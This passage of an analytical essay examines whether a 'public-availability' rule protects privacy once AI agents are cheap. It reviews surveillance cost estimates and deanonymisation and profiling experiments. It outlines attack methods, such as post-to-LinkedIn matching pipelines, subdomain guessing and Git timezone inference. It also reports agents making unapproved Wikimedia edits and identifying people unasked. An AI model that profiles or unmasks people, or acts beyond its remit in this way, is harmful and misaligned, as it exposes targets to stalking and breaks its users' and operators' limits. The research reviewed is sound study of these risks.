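Bankston and Soltani (2014) had already put prices on this kind of protection in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. After a Supreme Court case in which the police had followed a car by GPS for 28 days, they estimated what it would cost US federal agents to track a suspect. The table gives some of their estimates per hour of tracking.

| Method | Over one day | Over 28 days |
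|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $275 | $275 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $113 | $105 |
| GPS device on the car | $10 | $0.36 |
| Phone location from the phone company | $1.25 to $5.21 | $0.04 to $4.17 |

Most of the difference in cost comes from labour, at about $50 per agent per hour. A five-car pursuit needs five agents on duty throughout. A GPS device needs two agents for one hour to fit it and one hour to remove it. With a monthly fee of about $40, tracking a car this way for 28 days costs about $240 in total. A five-car pursuit over the same period would cost $184,800, which is 770 times as much.

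Bankston and Soltani suggest that a new technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it costs a tenth or less of what the old one did. By this test, GPS tracking violates that expectation but beeper tracking does not. They concede that the line is somewhat arbitrary, and they drew it for police searches under the US Constitution, so it does not directly apply to a private person using an agent. It is still useful as a rough guide, and a fall from $300 to $16 is well past the tenfold threshold.

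The estimates leave out the cost of reviewing and using the recorded movements. In 2014 a person had to read the log and work out what it meant, so GPS surveillance cost more than the table shows. An agent can now do much of that work.

Bankston and Soltani cite a survey of over seventy law enforcement agencies, 83% of which used GPS to track suspects. This fits the model, in which lower costs lead to more tracking, but it doesn't show how many of those suspects the police would otherwise have followed by car.

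### What persistence adds

The estimated hourly cost of GPS tracking falls from $10 to $0.36 over four weeks because the police pay for the installation only once. Following someone on foot costs $50 an hour however long the job lasts. Watching a web page with an agent is more like GPS tracking, because the user sets the task once and each further visit costs very little.

Suppose a swimming pool's website lists the day's instructors and their hours on a page that staff replace every midnight. One day a manager mistakenly uploads the internal version, which includes the instructors' home addresses, and takes it down three hours later.

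Someone who looked at the page once a week, at a random time, would have a 1.8% chance of seeing the addresses (3 hours of exposure ÷ 168 hours in a week). An agent that looked every six hours would have a 50% chance, and one that looked every hour would be certain to see them. In general, the chance of seeing a brief exposure is its length divided by the interval between visits, up to a maximum of 1.

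Taking the page down protects the instructors from people who have not yet seen it, but not from an agent that has saved a copy. An agent that keeps what it reads gradually collects material from many dates, some of which will no longer be public. It can obey the public-availability rule on every visit and still end up with a file that no anonymous stranger could now read. Preventing this would require a second rule that limits what an agent stores.

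The saved pages also reveal routines. One day's page shows only that a certain instructor is teaching that evening. After twelve weeks the agent has 84 pages, which show that she taught until nine every Thursday. Two weeks of pages would prove little, because if she worked four randomly chosen days a week, she would have a 33% chance of working both Thursdays. Her chance of working all twelve would be about 0.1%. Anyone with the saved pages would therefore have good reason to expect her at the pool next Thursday evening and, because of the manager's mistake, would also know which house she had left.

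None of this requires AI. A short program could save the page every hour, and web archives already hold old copies of many sites. But somebody has to write the program and fix it when the page's layout changes, and few people would do that to follow a swimming instructor. An agent lets someone who can't program do it with one request. Starting again under another name may not help either. Lermen and colleagues have tested whether models can match a Reddit user's older posts to their newer ones.

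### Costs that fall on the public source

Effort once limited how fast people could read a website and whom they investigated. When reading takes less effort, the website's operator may have to pay more to run the site.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, reports in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) that demand for its content has grown significantly since the start of 2024, especially for the 144 million files in its media library, Wikimedia Commons. Pixel Envy's article of the same title quotes the foundation's estimate that the bandwidth used for downloading multimedia had risen by 50% since January 2024. Most of the increase came from programs that collected images for AI models.

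According to Wikimedia, bots accounted for about 35% of page views in 2025 but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia copies to caching centres around the world. Bots also visit pages that hardly anyone reads, so their requests are more likely to go to a main data centre, which costs more.

The extra load left less capacity for surges in traffic. After former US president Jimmy Carter died, many people watched a video of his debate with Ronald Reagan, and pages loaded slowly for some visitors for about an hour. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation blamed AI scrapers. OECD's *AI Training Overloads Put Online Infrastructure at Risk* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, classes the slowdowns and costs at Wikimedia as harm that has already happened.

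These figures mostly concern programs that gather training data, which are simpler than agents and may read far more. More direct evidence came in October 2026, when Wikimedia announced that agents it believes OpenAI operated had visited millions of its pages and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets anyone query Wikidata, a free database of facts (Business Standard, *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May*, 2026). InternetUA's *Wikimedia звинуватила AI-агентів OpenAI у мільйонах запитів до своїх платформ* (2026) adds that the agents read mainly Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons.

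The service had suffered a partial outage in May. Half of external queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026). Wikimedia said only that the traffic "may have contributed" to the outage. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that the foundation also found unapproved edits by the agents, but had no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI said it was working with Wikimedia to analyse the activity.

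The agents' part in the outage is therefore uncertain. But anyone could access the pages and the query service, so the public-availability rule would not have restrained the agents' reading.

This is probably the easiest of the rule's faults to repair. An operator can limit how many requests its agents send. Willison sees no excuse for crawling Wikipedia, because Wikimedia offers its content as bulk downloads. Large users can also pay. *Mining the commons* discusses Wikimedia's paid-access deals with Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and others. One can read these deals as cost recovery, but the article raises the concern that they come close to fencing off a shared resource. A website's own limits work less well against bots that imitate human visitors. Wikimedia found that a massive number of these bots had visited Wikipedia in May and June 2025, according to heise online's *Wikipedia*.

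A bulk download reduces the load on a website, but it may not help the people described on the pages, because it also makes the whole collection easier to search.

### If attackers have their own agents

Most of the argument so far compares a world with agents to a world without them, but a developer can decide only what its own agent may read. If it blocks public pages, an attacker can switch to a competing product or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. No company can monitor or withdraw a model running on someone else's computer.

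In the model, protection depends only on the attacker's cheapest option. If one developer restricts its $16 agent and another agent does the same work for $16, the restriction protects none of the 200,000 people in the imaginary city. If the cheapest alternative costs $32, the restriction protects 80,000 of them.

Honest users lose something whether or not agents can read public pages. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents a profiling tool that could also warn people how much their online activity reveals, preferably before they post. Agents could not give that warning without reading public pages.

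This argument seems right about determined attackers who have many targets. It is weaker for attackers with only one, because setting up your own agent has a one-off cost. Let S be that cost, including the attacker's time, and n the number of people the attacker investigates. The cost per person is then c + S/n. If S is $200 and c is $16, someone investigating a thousand people pays $16.20 for each, while someone looking only for a former partner pays $216. A restriction on the products that people already have could therefore deter the second person while making almost no difference to the first.

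Default access matters for casual misuse for the same reason. A mass-market assistant such as Meta's Muse gives an investigative tool to people who would never have set one up, and they can use it while they are angry with somebody. Police databases offer a partial comparison. The Cato Institute (2026), a US think tank that campaigns against government surveillance, reports that officers across the country have faced investigation and prosecution for using location-tracking databases to stalk former partners and harass others. It argues that audit logs recorded these abuses without preventing them. The officers had access through their work and did not have to build anything. However, the databases were not public, and the cases can't show how many of the officers would have found another way.

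The argument about attackers also doesn't cover accidental harm. A user who asks an agent to check a tradesman's reviews might receive his home address and an account of his divorce. An operator might slow down a small website without meaning to. Neither would have switched to an open-weight model to get that result, so restricting the agent they were using would prevent it.

Lower costs also increase the number of people able to profile others. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) puts the cost of a comprehensive profile at less than $3 and concludes that such attacks are within reach of individuals as well as large operators. For their basic attack on the open web, Lermen and colleagues gave existing agents a summary of a person's posts and asked who the person was. This required little special equipment, but they withheld their exact prompts and tool settings to prevent misuse.

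The ease of the attack supports both sides. Ordinary products already give many people this ability, so their defaults matter, but one developer's restriction will achieve little if the others do nothing. If all the main developers adopted a restriction, casual users would have only more laborious options, and the protection would depend on how laborious those were. If open-weight agents became as easy to set up as an ordinary app, S would fall towards zero and the restriction would no longer deter even someone with a single target, though it could still prevent accidents among people who stayed with the restricted products.

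## Experiments on identifying anonymous people

The argument that falling costs expose more people depends on agents being able to do an investigator's work. Since December 2025, several research teams have tested this by giving agents posts, interviews or records without names and counting how many of the people the agents could identify.

An agent in these tests may decline to answer, so both precision and recall matter. An agent that names one person correctly and gives no answer for 99 others has 100% precision and 1% recall.

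### Naming people from their posts

It is hard to test whether an agent can unmask an anonymous account, because usually only the owner knows whose it is. Lermen and colleagues therefore used 338 people whose identities were known because they had linked to their LinkedIn pages from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A language model summarised each user's posts and deleted anything that would lead straight to the person in a web search, such as usernames, personal websites and code repositories. It kept broader clues, including universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each user from the summary.

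The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, misidentified 25, and gave no answer for 86. The published counts omit one user. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The team also ran two smaller tests on Reddit users.

| People | Number | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News users | 338 | 226 | 25 | 67% | 90% |
| Academics on Reddit | 25 | 13 | 5 | 52% | 72% |
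| Reddit users discussing software careers | 36 | 9 | 1 | 25% | 90% |

The careers group was probably harder to identify because many of its members' posts covered general software topics without mentioning an employer or a project.

Lermen and colleagues concede that their edited Hacker News profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Someone who links to their LinkedIn profile has no reason to keep their home town or a former employer out of their posts, and those clues remain after the researchers delete the name. A whistleblower would be more careful and might add false details. The 67% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of people an agent could identify among those trying to stay anonymous.

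The researchers estimate that the same work could take a human investigator hours, but they did not time one. The experiment therefore measures the agent's cost well but gives only a rough estimate of how much the agent saves.

### Interviews without names

Testing agents on people who were really anonymous avoids this selection problem, but nobody can be sure which identifications are right. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) describes an attack on the scientists' interviews. A language model picked out 24 interviews that mentioned published work, and an agent searched the web for publications that matched each description.

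The agent reported very high confidence in seven matches. Li compared the interviews with the publications and accepted six of them. In the seventh case, the paper was probably still under review, although the agent had found earlier work by many of the same people. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the matched publications were theses, which identified the interviewee because they have only one author, whereas a paper with five authors would leave five candidates.

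The publications and interviews were all public, and the publications were harmless. In the interviews, however, people doubted their own technical skills, criticised collaborators and described uses of AI that their employers or journals might forbid. Identifying an interviewee by matching the interview to a publication could therefore damage that person's reputation, even though neither document could do so alone.

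Li alerted Anthropic within a day of the release. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the publication of their transcripts, and it called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But the interviewer had assured people in the general workforce group that nothing they shared would be "personally attributed" to them, so they could reasonably have expected to stay anonymous.

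Two other teams got similar results. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists. Their agent named 11, and they judged nine of the names to be right. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) also reports identifying six people, but outsiders can't tell whether they are the same six as Li's because neither team published the names. Li's six and Lermen and colleagues' nine are about a quarter of the scientists each team tried to identify, but both teams had selected interviews that discussed past research. They are 5% and 7% of all 125 scientists.

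These counts rest on researchers' judgement of whether a match looked right. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tried a stricter method on all 1,250 interviews. In the first pass, the agent gave a confident answer for 124 interviews, but 60 of those answers pointed to Anthropic's dataset and three to a business, rather than to a person. Wen and Li then repeated the searches and accepted a name only if it came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 people, or 3.4% of the total. Repetition removes random errors, but an agent might make the same mistake every time, for example by always choosing the best-known person in a small field.

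Wen and Li then created 822 artificial interviews about real people, so that they could check the models' answers. They chose people from a Reddit forum where users introduce themselves and invite questions, and collected facts from the web pages those users had linked to. A language model wrote an interview based on each person's facts, and the researchers removed names and other direct identifiers. They tested 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people. Two of those five used open-weight models, whose use no developer can supervise.

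On average, the agents confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's university, subject and publications appear together in public indexes, and few people share all three. A film credit is less distinctive because the whole cast shares it.

The artificial interviews probably make the task easier than real ones would. Every fact in them came from a web page, whereas people in a real interview mention many things that appear nowhere online.

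Wen and Li also ran some models with and without web search, which comes close to measuring the marginal risk of web access. The open-weight model Kimi K3 gave confident identifications for 39.4% of the interviews with search and 12.3% without it. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 35.2% and 5.6%. More than 90% of these confident answers were correct in both cases. Web access therefore accounted for most of the confident identifications, but the models had learnt enough about some people in training to name them without searching.

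### Matching accounts in bulk

An attacker who wants to link thousands of accounts cannot afford a separate web investigation for each possible pair. Lermen and colleagues built a cheaper system for this purpose. They also reversed the task: starting with a known person's LinkedIn profile, the system had to find that person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News, as a stalker might. It works in four stages:

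1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a short summary of identifying facts, such as occupation, city and interests.
2. **Search.** Software converts every summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then shortlists the 100 accounts closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A language model chooses the best match from the shortlist or rejects them all, and a more capable model checks the choice.
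4. **Calibrate.** The checking model gives each match a confidence score, and the attacker discards matches below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold improves precision but lowers recall.

The table gives recall for 987 LinkedIn profiles, with the threshold set to reach each level of precision.

| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Classical method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
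| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% |

The classical method adapts the Netflix attack to compare 332 fixed attributes, such as employers and programming languages. The original attack used tables of ratings, which are much more structured than forum posts, so the adaptation's near-zero recall here does not show how well a patient human could do.

The 45.1% recall is less exact than it looks, because at 99% precision it represents about 445 correct matches and only four or five wrong ones. A few more errors could move the threshold a long way. In the same paper, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% recall at 99% precision for the full pool of 89,000. Even this lower recall is far above the classical method's.

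Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. For a pool of N candidates, Lermen and colleagues fitted the line

recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(N)

so each tenfold increase in the pool costs about nine percentage points. Singling out one person from ten times as many candidates takes only 3.3 more bits of information, which a long posting history can often supply. The line predicts recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. The second prediction is for a pool more than a thousand times larger than any they tested, so it is little more than a guess.

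How much a person has posted matters more. In another test, Lermen and colleagues took 9,781 Reddit users who had posted about films in both the main film forum and at least one of five smaller ones. They treated each user's posts in the main forum and those in the smaller forums as two separate accounts, then tried to match the two using only opinions about films.

| Films discussed in both places | Users | Recall at 90% precision |
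|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,729 | 3.1% |
| 2 to 4 | 3,693 | 8.4% |
| 5 to 9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was only 8.5%, because nearly half of the users had discussed just one film in both places. Most people can find an average like this reassuring, but it can badly understate the risk to the most active users.

The researchers also split 5,000 Reddit users' histories by date, leaving a one-year gap between the older and newer posts. This time they could use everything the person had written about, and they matched 67.3% of users at 90% precision from a pool of 10,000. The test resembles someone abandoning one account and opening another. But a person who does that to escape attention may avoid old subjects, whereas the people in the test kept using the same account.

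### When most targets have no match

Most of these tests included only people the agent could find. A real attacker will also try accounts whose owners have left no usable trace elsewhere, and any name the agent proposes for those accounts will be wrong.

Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, measured how often an AI agent could identify people from phone location data in an experiment with 43 volunteers in Switzerland. They simulated three weeks of data around each volunteer's real home and workplace, imitating the files that data brokers sell. The agent worked out the two addresses and searched public directories, registers and websites for a name. It spent an average of $2.24 and 17 minutes on each person.

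The researchers had searched the web by hand and concluded that 25 of the volunteers could be named, two could be traced only to a household, and 16 could not be identified. The agent correctly named 18 of the 25 and wrongly named one of the 16. Because its answers were scored against the hand search, the experiment could not have shown an agent outperforming a person. But it does show how open directories can turn a purchased file of coordinates into a record of a named person's movements.

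Suppose an attacker runs an agent on 1,000 anonymous accounts, and only 100 of them belong to people the agent could find. If the agent does as well on those 100 as it did on the Hacker News users, it names 67 correctly and 7 wrongly. If it also gives a wrong name for one in 16 of the other 900, that adds 56 errors. Its precision, the share of the names it gives that are correct, is then 67 ÷ (67 + 7 + 56), or about 52%, compared with 90% when everyone has a match.

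The result depends heavily on the error rate for people without a match. There was one mistake in 16 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from less than 1% to about 30%.

| Share of unmatched people wrongly named | Wrong names among the 900 | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 81% |
| 6.25% (one in 16) | 56 | 52% |
| 30% | 270 | 19% |

Lermen and colleagues give a general formula for this calculation. Let π be the share of targets who have a match, r the share of those whom the attack names correctly, and w the share of those whom it names wrongly. Let f be the share of people without a match for whom it gives any name. Then

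precision = πr ÷ (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

The example above keeps the agent's threshold the same, so its precision falls as matches become rarer. Lermen and colleagues' own analysis is more favourable to the attacker. They instead raised the threshold to keep precision at 90% and calculated how much recall was left, using the Reddit accounts split by date and a simpler version of their system. Recall never fell below about 9%, even when only one target in 10,000 had a match. An attacker who can tell good guesses from bad ones can therefore keep most identifications correct by naming fewer people.

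The researchers' data can't support the claim about one in 10,000. To reach 90% precision when one target in 10,000 has a match, an attack with 9% recall could wrongly name only about one in a million of the people without a match. The researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even if the attack made no mistakes on them, its true error rate could be as high as about 6 in 10,000, which would lower precision to between 1% and 2%. When one target in ten has a match, the same error rate would still give about 94% precision. The conclusion is much safer in that case, although the attack would identify only 9% of the people who have a match.

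Other studies also need this correction. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tests whether an AI company could recognise users who send it requests through an anonymising service. In one set of coding conversations, the attack linked at least one conversation to its author for 50% to 75% of users, but at a false-positive rate of 10%. At that rate, the attack would give wrong names to about 90 of 900 people who have no match.

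Matches are rarer for some attackers than for others. A company that runs an agent over every account on a forum will be searching for many people it cannot find. A manager who suspects that one of eight employees wrote a critical post starts with a short list that probably includes the author, so false matches are less of a problem.

### Two old releases revisited

Ko and colleagues also re-created two well-known privacy failures to test whether agents could replace the specialists behind the original attacks. One was the Netflix attack, which used a purpose-built scoring method. They drew three random samples of 1,000 subscribers from the Netflix data and gave agents a few of one subscriber's ratings, after changing about half of them by one star and moving the dates by up to three weeks. The agents could write and run code but could not search the web, and they received only a general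 description of the task.

| Ratings known | Classical method | GPT-5 | Claude 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.0% | 79.2% | 53.3% |
| 4 | 90.5% | 94.8% | 97.3% |
| 6 | 96.7% | 97.4% | 93.1% |
| 8 | 98.3% | 99.0% | 97.3% |

GPT-5's advantage is large only when the attacker knows two ratings, and part of that advantage comes from how Ko and colleagues set up the classical method. In the column above, the method allows dates to differ by up to 14 days, although the researchers had moved some by as much as 21. When it allowed 21 days, the classical method found 60.2% of subscribers, still 19 percentage points below GPT-5.

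With two ratings, Claude 4.5 did slightly worse than the classical method, and its results varied widely between the three samples. Ko and colleagues found that it often failed to choose between several plausible candidates, while GPT-5 made better use of weak clues such as how close the dates were. With four or more ratings, all three methods worked well. For tidy data of this kind, agents mainly reduce the expertise an attacker needs. The test was easier than the original attack, since singling out one of 1,000 records takes about 10 bits of information rather than 19.

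The second case used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. Identifying anyone from them had taken laborious checking by hand. Ko and colleagues discarded histories in which users appeared to have searched for their own names. From the rest, they chose 40 in which users repeatedly searched for the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. An agent with web search proposed identities, and the researchers corroborated ten of them with public evidence.

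In one case, the agent found searches about a specialised profession, local institutions and particular kinds of venue. Each clue fitted many people, but public records showed only one person who fitted them all. Attaching a name to a search history also connects that person to its searches about illness, debt, legal disputes or family trouble. The people who typed those searches in 2006 could not have taken into account tools that appeared two decades later.

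The researchers chose 40 histories with many clues, so identifying ten people does not show that an agent could identify a quarter of AOL's users. The agent had less success with ChatGPT conversations. From a collection of 1,916 sessions, a model selected 30 conversations that touched on private matters, and the agent identified one person from them. The researchers could confirm the name because the logs came from a group of at most twelve known users. Most of the other conversations supported only a broad description of the user.

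### Recognising a writer

Writing style can also reveal who someone is. Stylometry measures it using features such as sentence length, vocabulary and punctuation. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested whether an agent given these measurements could identify who wrote news articles.

The agent did fairly well when it had a suspected author. Half of the test articles were by one journalist, and the agent had to pick them out after studying 500 of that journalist's other articles. It scored 0.827 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. With only ten articles to study, it scored 0.674.

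When the agent had no suspect, it usually failed to identify the author. Even with a prepared database of journalists and their work, it ranked the true author first for 7.8% of articles and in the top three for 15.6%. When it had to find candidates on the web, it never identified the author. The search was the main obstacle, since a list of 20 candidates included the true author for only 1.2% of articles.

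Newer models have surpassed these results. *Frontier models need only one text* (Iyyer, 2026) reported in November that a model could often name an author after reading a single piece of writing, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews, which were written in 2020 for ICML, a machine learning conference, and had never been public. The model also gave the right username for 69% of comments by Reddit users who had posted more than 500 times in the past year.

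Models differ greatly at this task. According to a Chinese news report on the research, *审稿人匿名的时代结束了！Claude一句话就能找出谁是谁* (一水, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 named 48.8% of the reviewers, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. Fable 5.2 scored 56% on a further 398 private reviews from other conferences, so the first result was not limited to one conference.

Iyyer found that accuracy depended on how much of an author's writing was in the model's training data, so someone who has published little may still be hard to recognise. The test also does not isolate writing style. Reviewers usually assess work in their own field, so a model might also recognise them by their interests and opinions.

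A rule about what an agent may access can stop it from opening a researcher's website, but doesn't affect what the model learnt from the researcher's published work during training. In this case, the review was private, but the model had already learnt from the public material that exposed the reviewer.

### Linking that nobody asked for

In all of these attacks, someone was deliberately trying to identify people. The third premise, that the agent adds no new actor or action, would be harder to defend if agents identified people while doing ordinary work for users who had no interest in those people's identities.

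Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink. Each case has two invented tables of ten people. One table identifies the people and the other is anonymous, and exactly one person appears in both. The tables share five columns, two of which contain distinctive details. In one example, a user wants to know whether customers who review more products also spend more over time. The agent has a list of identified customers' purchases and an anonymous log of reviews. The user does not ask who wrote the reviews.

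In 16 of 20 cases of this type, Claude 4.5 identified the person who appeared in both tables. The researchers also tested cases where the clues were times and places, and cases with a mixture of clues, for a total of 60 cases for each model and kind of request.

| Model | Nobody asks for an identity | User asks who is in both tables | User asks for a particular person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 77% | 92% | 98% |
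| o4-mini | 40% | 48% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 85% | 85% |

The first column is direct evidence against the third premise. An analyst who asked about spending, with no plan to identify anyone, could learn which customer had written an anonymous complaint. The agent was not helping an attacker, and without it the analyst might never have compared the two tables row by row.

The test favoured linking in several ways. The tables were tiny, one match always existed, and there were no near-identical people to confuse the agent. Each task required both tables, which gave the agent a reason to compare them. Ko and colleagues also scripted the conversations to draw out a guess about identity, even when the user's stated purpose was harmless. The percentages therefore don't measure how often an agent would link records in a real office.

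GPT-5 found the match in 51 of 60 cases when the user asked who was in both tables, but in only 8 of 60 when nobody asked for an identity. Unrequested identification therefore seems to depend on how a model behaves as well as on how capable it is. In the same experiments, a privacy instruction made it much rarer.

The agents had no web access in this test, so it does not show that they would identify people unasked from public pages. But a company could easily give an agent its customer records and let it browse review sites. The agent would be allowed to read the review sites under the public-availability rule because anyone can read them, and the company would separately approve access to its own records. Neither step would involve checking whether the agent might match a reviewer to a customer.

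## Experiments on profiling named people

Most people who look someone up already know the person's name. A landlord has it from an application form, and a jealous former partner knows it from the relationship. They need an agent only to find out more about the person, not to identify them. The agent can search for the name, then use each fact it finds to search further.

Paleka and colleagues tested how much an agent can find out in this way about consenting volunteers. The agent starts with a name and enough detail to distinguish the person from others with the same name. With almost no human help, it searches, compares what it finds, tests its guesses and writes a dossier. The researchers have kept details of the agent's design private because of the risk of misuse. Two press reports describe the study at length: Antipov's *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности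 заканчивается* (2026), on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, and *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿.

### An agent against private investigators

The researchers hired three professional investigators, at an average of $72 an hour, to answer 88 questions about seven of the volunteers. The questions covered family ties, romantic relationships, places of residence and other details of their lives. The investigators could use their normal tools, including paid databases and AI services. The agent had to answer the same questions, and Antipov reports the results below.

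| Who investigated | Average cost of an investigation | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Professional investigators, about four hours | $284 | 55% |
| Agent, small budget | $16 | 55% |
| Agent, larger budget | $70 | 78% |

With about 13 questions per person, the investigators cost roughly $41 per correct answer and the agent $2.30. Raising the agent's budget from $16 to $70 produced about three more correct answers per person, at nearly $19 each. These additional answers cost about eight times as much as the earlier ones, but less than half the investigators' average.

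The agent also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could, although they were paid professionals with their own AI tools and had four hours to work. This weakens one defence of the public-availability rule, which is that attackers have already worked out whatever public pages imply. The investigators might have found the answers in forty hours, but the defence would then depend on someone being willing to pay for that much work.

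The conditions favoured the agent in some respects, because the investigators could not interview witnesses, visit places or use some sources that are not available online. A phone call to a neighbour, for example, might reveal something that no website contains. The result therefore applies only to desk research, which is one part of an investigator's work.

The sample was also small, at seven people. A single person whom the agent found unusually easy to profile could have raised its score by up to 14 percentage points, so the size of its lead at $70 is uncertain. The difference in cost is more certain. Even if the agent had needed three times the budget to match the investigators, it would have cost only a sixth as much as they did.

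The $16 doesn't include the cost of checking the answers. If a careful client paid an investigator to check them for an hour, the total would rise to $88 and the saving would shrink from eighteenfold to about threefold. A suspicious boyfriend probably wouldn't have them checked, so he would still pay only $16.

### What the volunteers read about themselves

According to both press reports, the agent wrote full dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom read theirs to the end and completed a questionnaire. The average dossier had 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100, six times as much as the answers to a few pointed questions. Under the value-and-cost model, fewer people would therefore be worth a full dossier.

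The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to produce something comparable. At the investigators' average rate, that would cost $2,160, or about 22 times as much as the agent. But few people know how long such an investigation takes, and 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could do it at all. The trial with real investigators is better evidence about cost, although it found a fairly similar ratio.

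Paleka and colleagues write that the agent "occasionally" found evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. In one dossier, it worked out the dates of two relationships and showed that they overlapped. The volunteer, who had thought the affair was well hidden, confirmed this. In other dossiers, the agent identified a family tie to a senior military officer, a long-used anonymous social media account, and the disappearance years earlier of a volunteer's father, which most of the volunteer's friends did not know about.

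Many of the surprises came from old posts, technical metadata, or things that relatives and acquaintances had put online, so even a careful person can be exposed by a cousin's photo album. One dossier mentioned a relative in a psychiatric institution. The volunteer had consented to the investigation, but the relative presumably had not. An agent that profiles one person will often collect facts about several others.

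The median volunteer counted 11 surprising findings. About 80% reported at least one particularly striking fact, but press reports differ on what they were asked. Antipov writes that they considered the fact extremely hard to find, while 爱范儿 says it shocked them. About 27% thought the information could do serious harm. After reading their own dossiers, 42% thought AI assistants should usually refuse to profile people, and 14% thought assistants should usually help.

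These percentages describe the 89 people who finished. Among everyone profiled, the share who would have rated the potential harm as high could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the other 51 or so would have, to 54%, if all of them would have. Volunteers also differ from the public in ways that are hard to correct for. Someone with a dangerous secret may not sign up to have an agent look for it, which would make the study understate the harm. But people who are active online may be more curious about what an agent can find, and there is more to find about them.

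One volunteer tried to mislead the agent with false clues, including an invented girlfriend thanked in a paper's acknowledgements, a false birth year and home town on social media, and slightly altered internship dates on LinkedIn. The agent noted in its finished dossier that the subject seemed to be deliberately using mild obfuscation. Only the invented girlfriend had any effect, and checking whether she existed used just 5% more of the agent's budget. This is a single case, but it suggests that a few false details may offer little protection.

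### Findings that nobody had published

Paleka and colleagues gave the agent "only sources that anyone can query online". These include more than pages that somebody chose to publish, as two of the agent's methods show.

One technique was to guess subdomains, the optional first part of a web address, such as "photos" in photos.example.org. A program can try thousands of likely words in front of a person's domain and see which addresses respond. A family album at such an address may have no password, but if no other page links to it, its owner may reasonably expect that only people given the address will see it. The album counts as public under the rule of thumb, because any stranger could have made the same guess. A stricter rule that admitted only indexed pages, like OpenAI's link check, would exclude most pages found this way.

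That stricter rule would not affect the agent's use of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Git records the time and time zone set on the author's computer with every saved change. If a programmer's changes show Paris time for months and then Tokyo time for two weeks, the programmer has probably been to Japan or Korea. The programmer chose to publish the code, and the time stamps came with it, but hardly anyone would think of a code repository as a record of their travels.

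A home address in one dossier is an even harder case. According to 爱范儿, the volunteer was sure that the address appeared nowhere online and concluded that the agent had deduced it. The volunteer may have been wrong, since people often don't know which registers and data brokers list them. But if the agent did deduce the address, there is no page on which to run the logged-out browser test, even if every source the agent used would pass it. Calling the address "public" would mean that a fact is public whenever someone could work it out from public material, and few people who post a photo of their street would agree to that.

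The agent had no access to closed government or company systems, but it also used sources that a strict version of the rule would forbid. Antipov lists commercial databases among them, including services that search leaked data. An agent confined to free pages that load without a login would presumably find less, so these results are better evidence about a loose rule, under which anything on sale or already leaked counts as public. People who want to keep the rule could tighten it, but they would then need a test for whether a source lawfully published its contents, which is much harder to automate than a check for a login screen.

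### From exposed facts to inferred ones

*Profiling for Pennies* separates what an agent finds into three tiers, according to how much work it takes to get there.

| Tier | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed | A keyword search | An email address on a university page |
| Inferred | Understanding one text | A driver complains about waiting for a "hook turn", so probably lives in Melbourne |
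| Aggregated | Combining several sources | A workplace on LinkedIn and check-ins at a gym reveal someone's daily route |

The researchers asked 60 people how invasive each tier was. The participants considered aggregated information the most invasive and exposed information the least. But when asked whether investigating public information violates privacy at all, they gave answers ranging from no invasion to a severe one. They agreed more about the results of profiling than about whether reading the pages is legitimate, and the public-availability rule addresses only the legitimacy of reading them.

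The researchers built a profiling tool that starts with a full name and an employer or university. It works in a loop:

1. A language model writes search queries based on everything known so far.
2. It scores the short extract shown with each search result for relevance, novelty and likely value. If the three scores add up to at least a set threshold, the tool opens the page.
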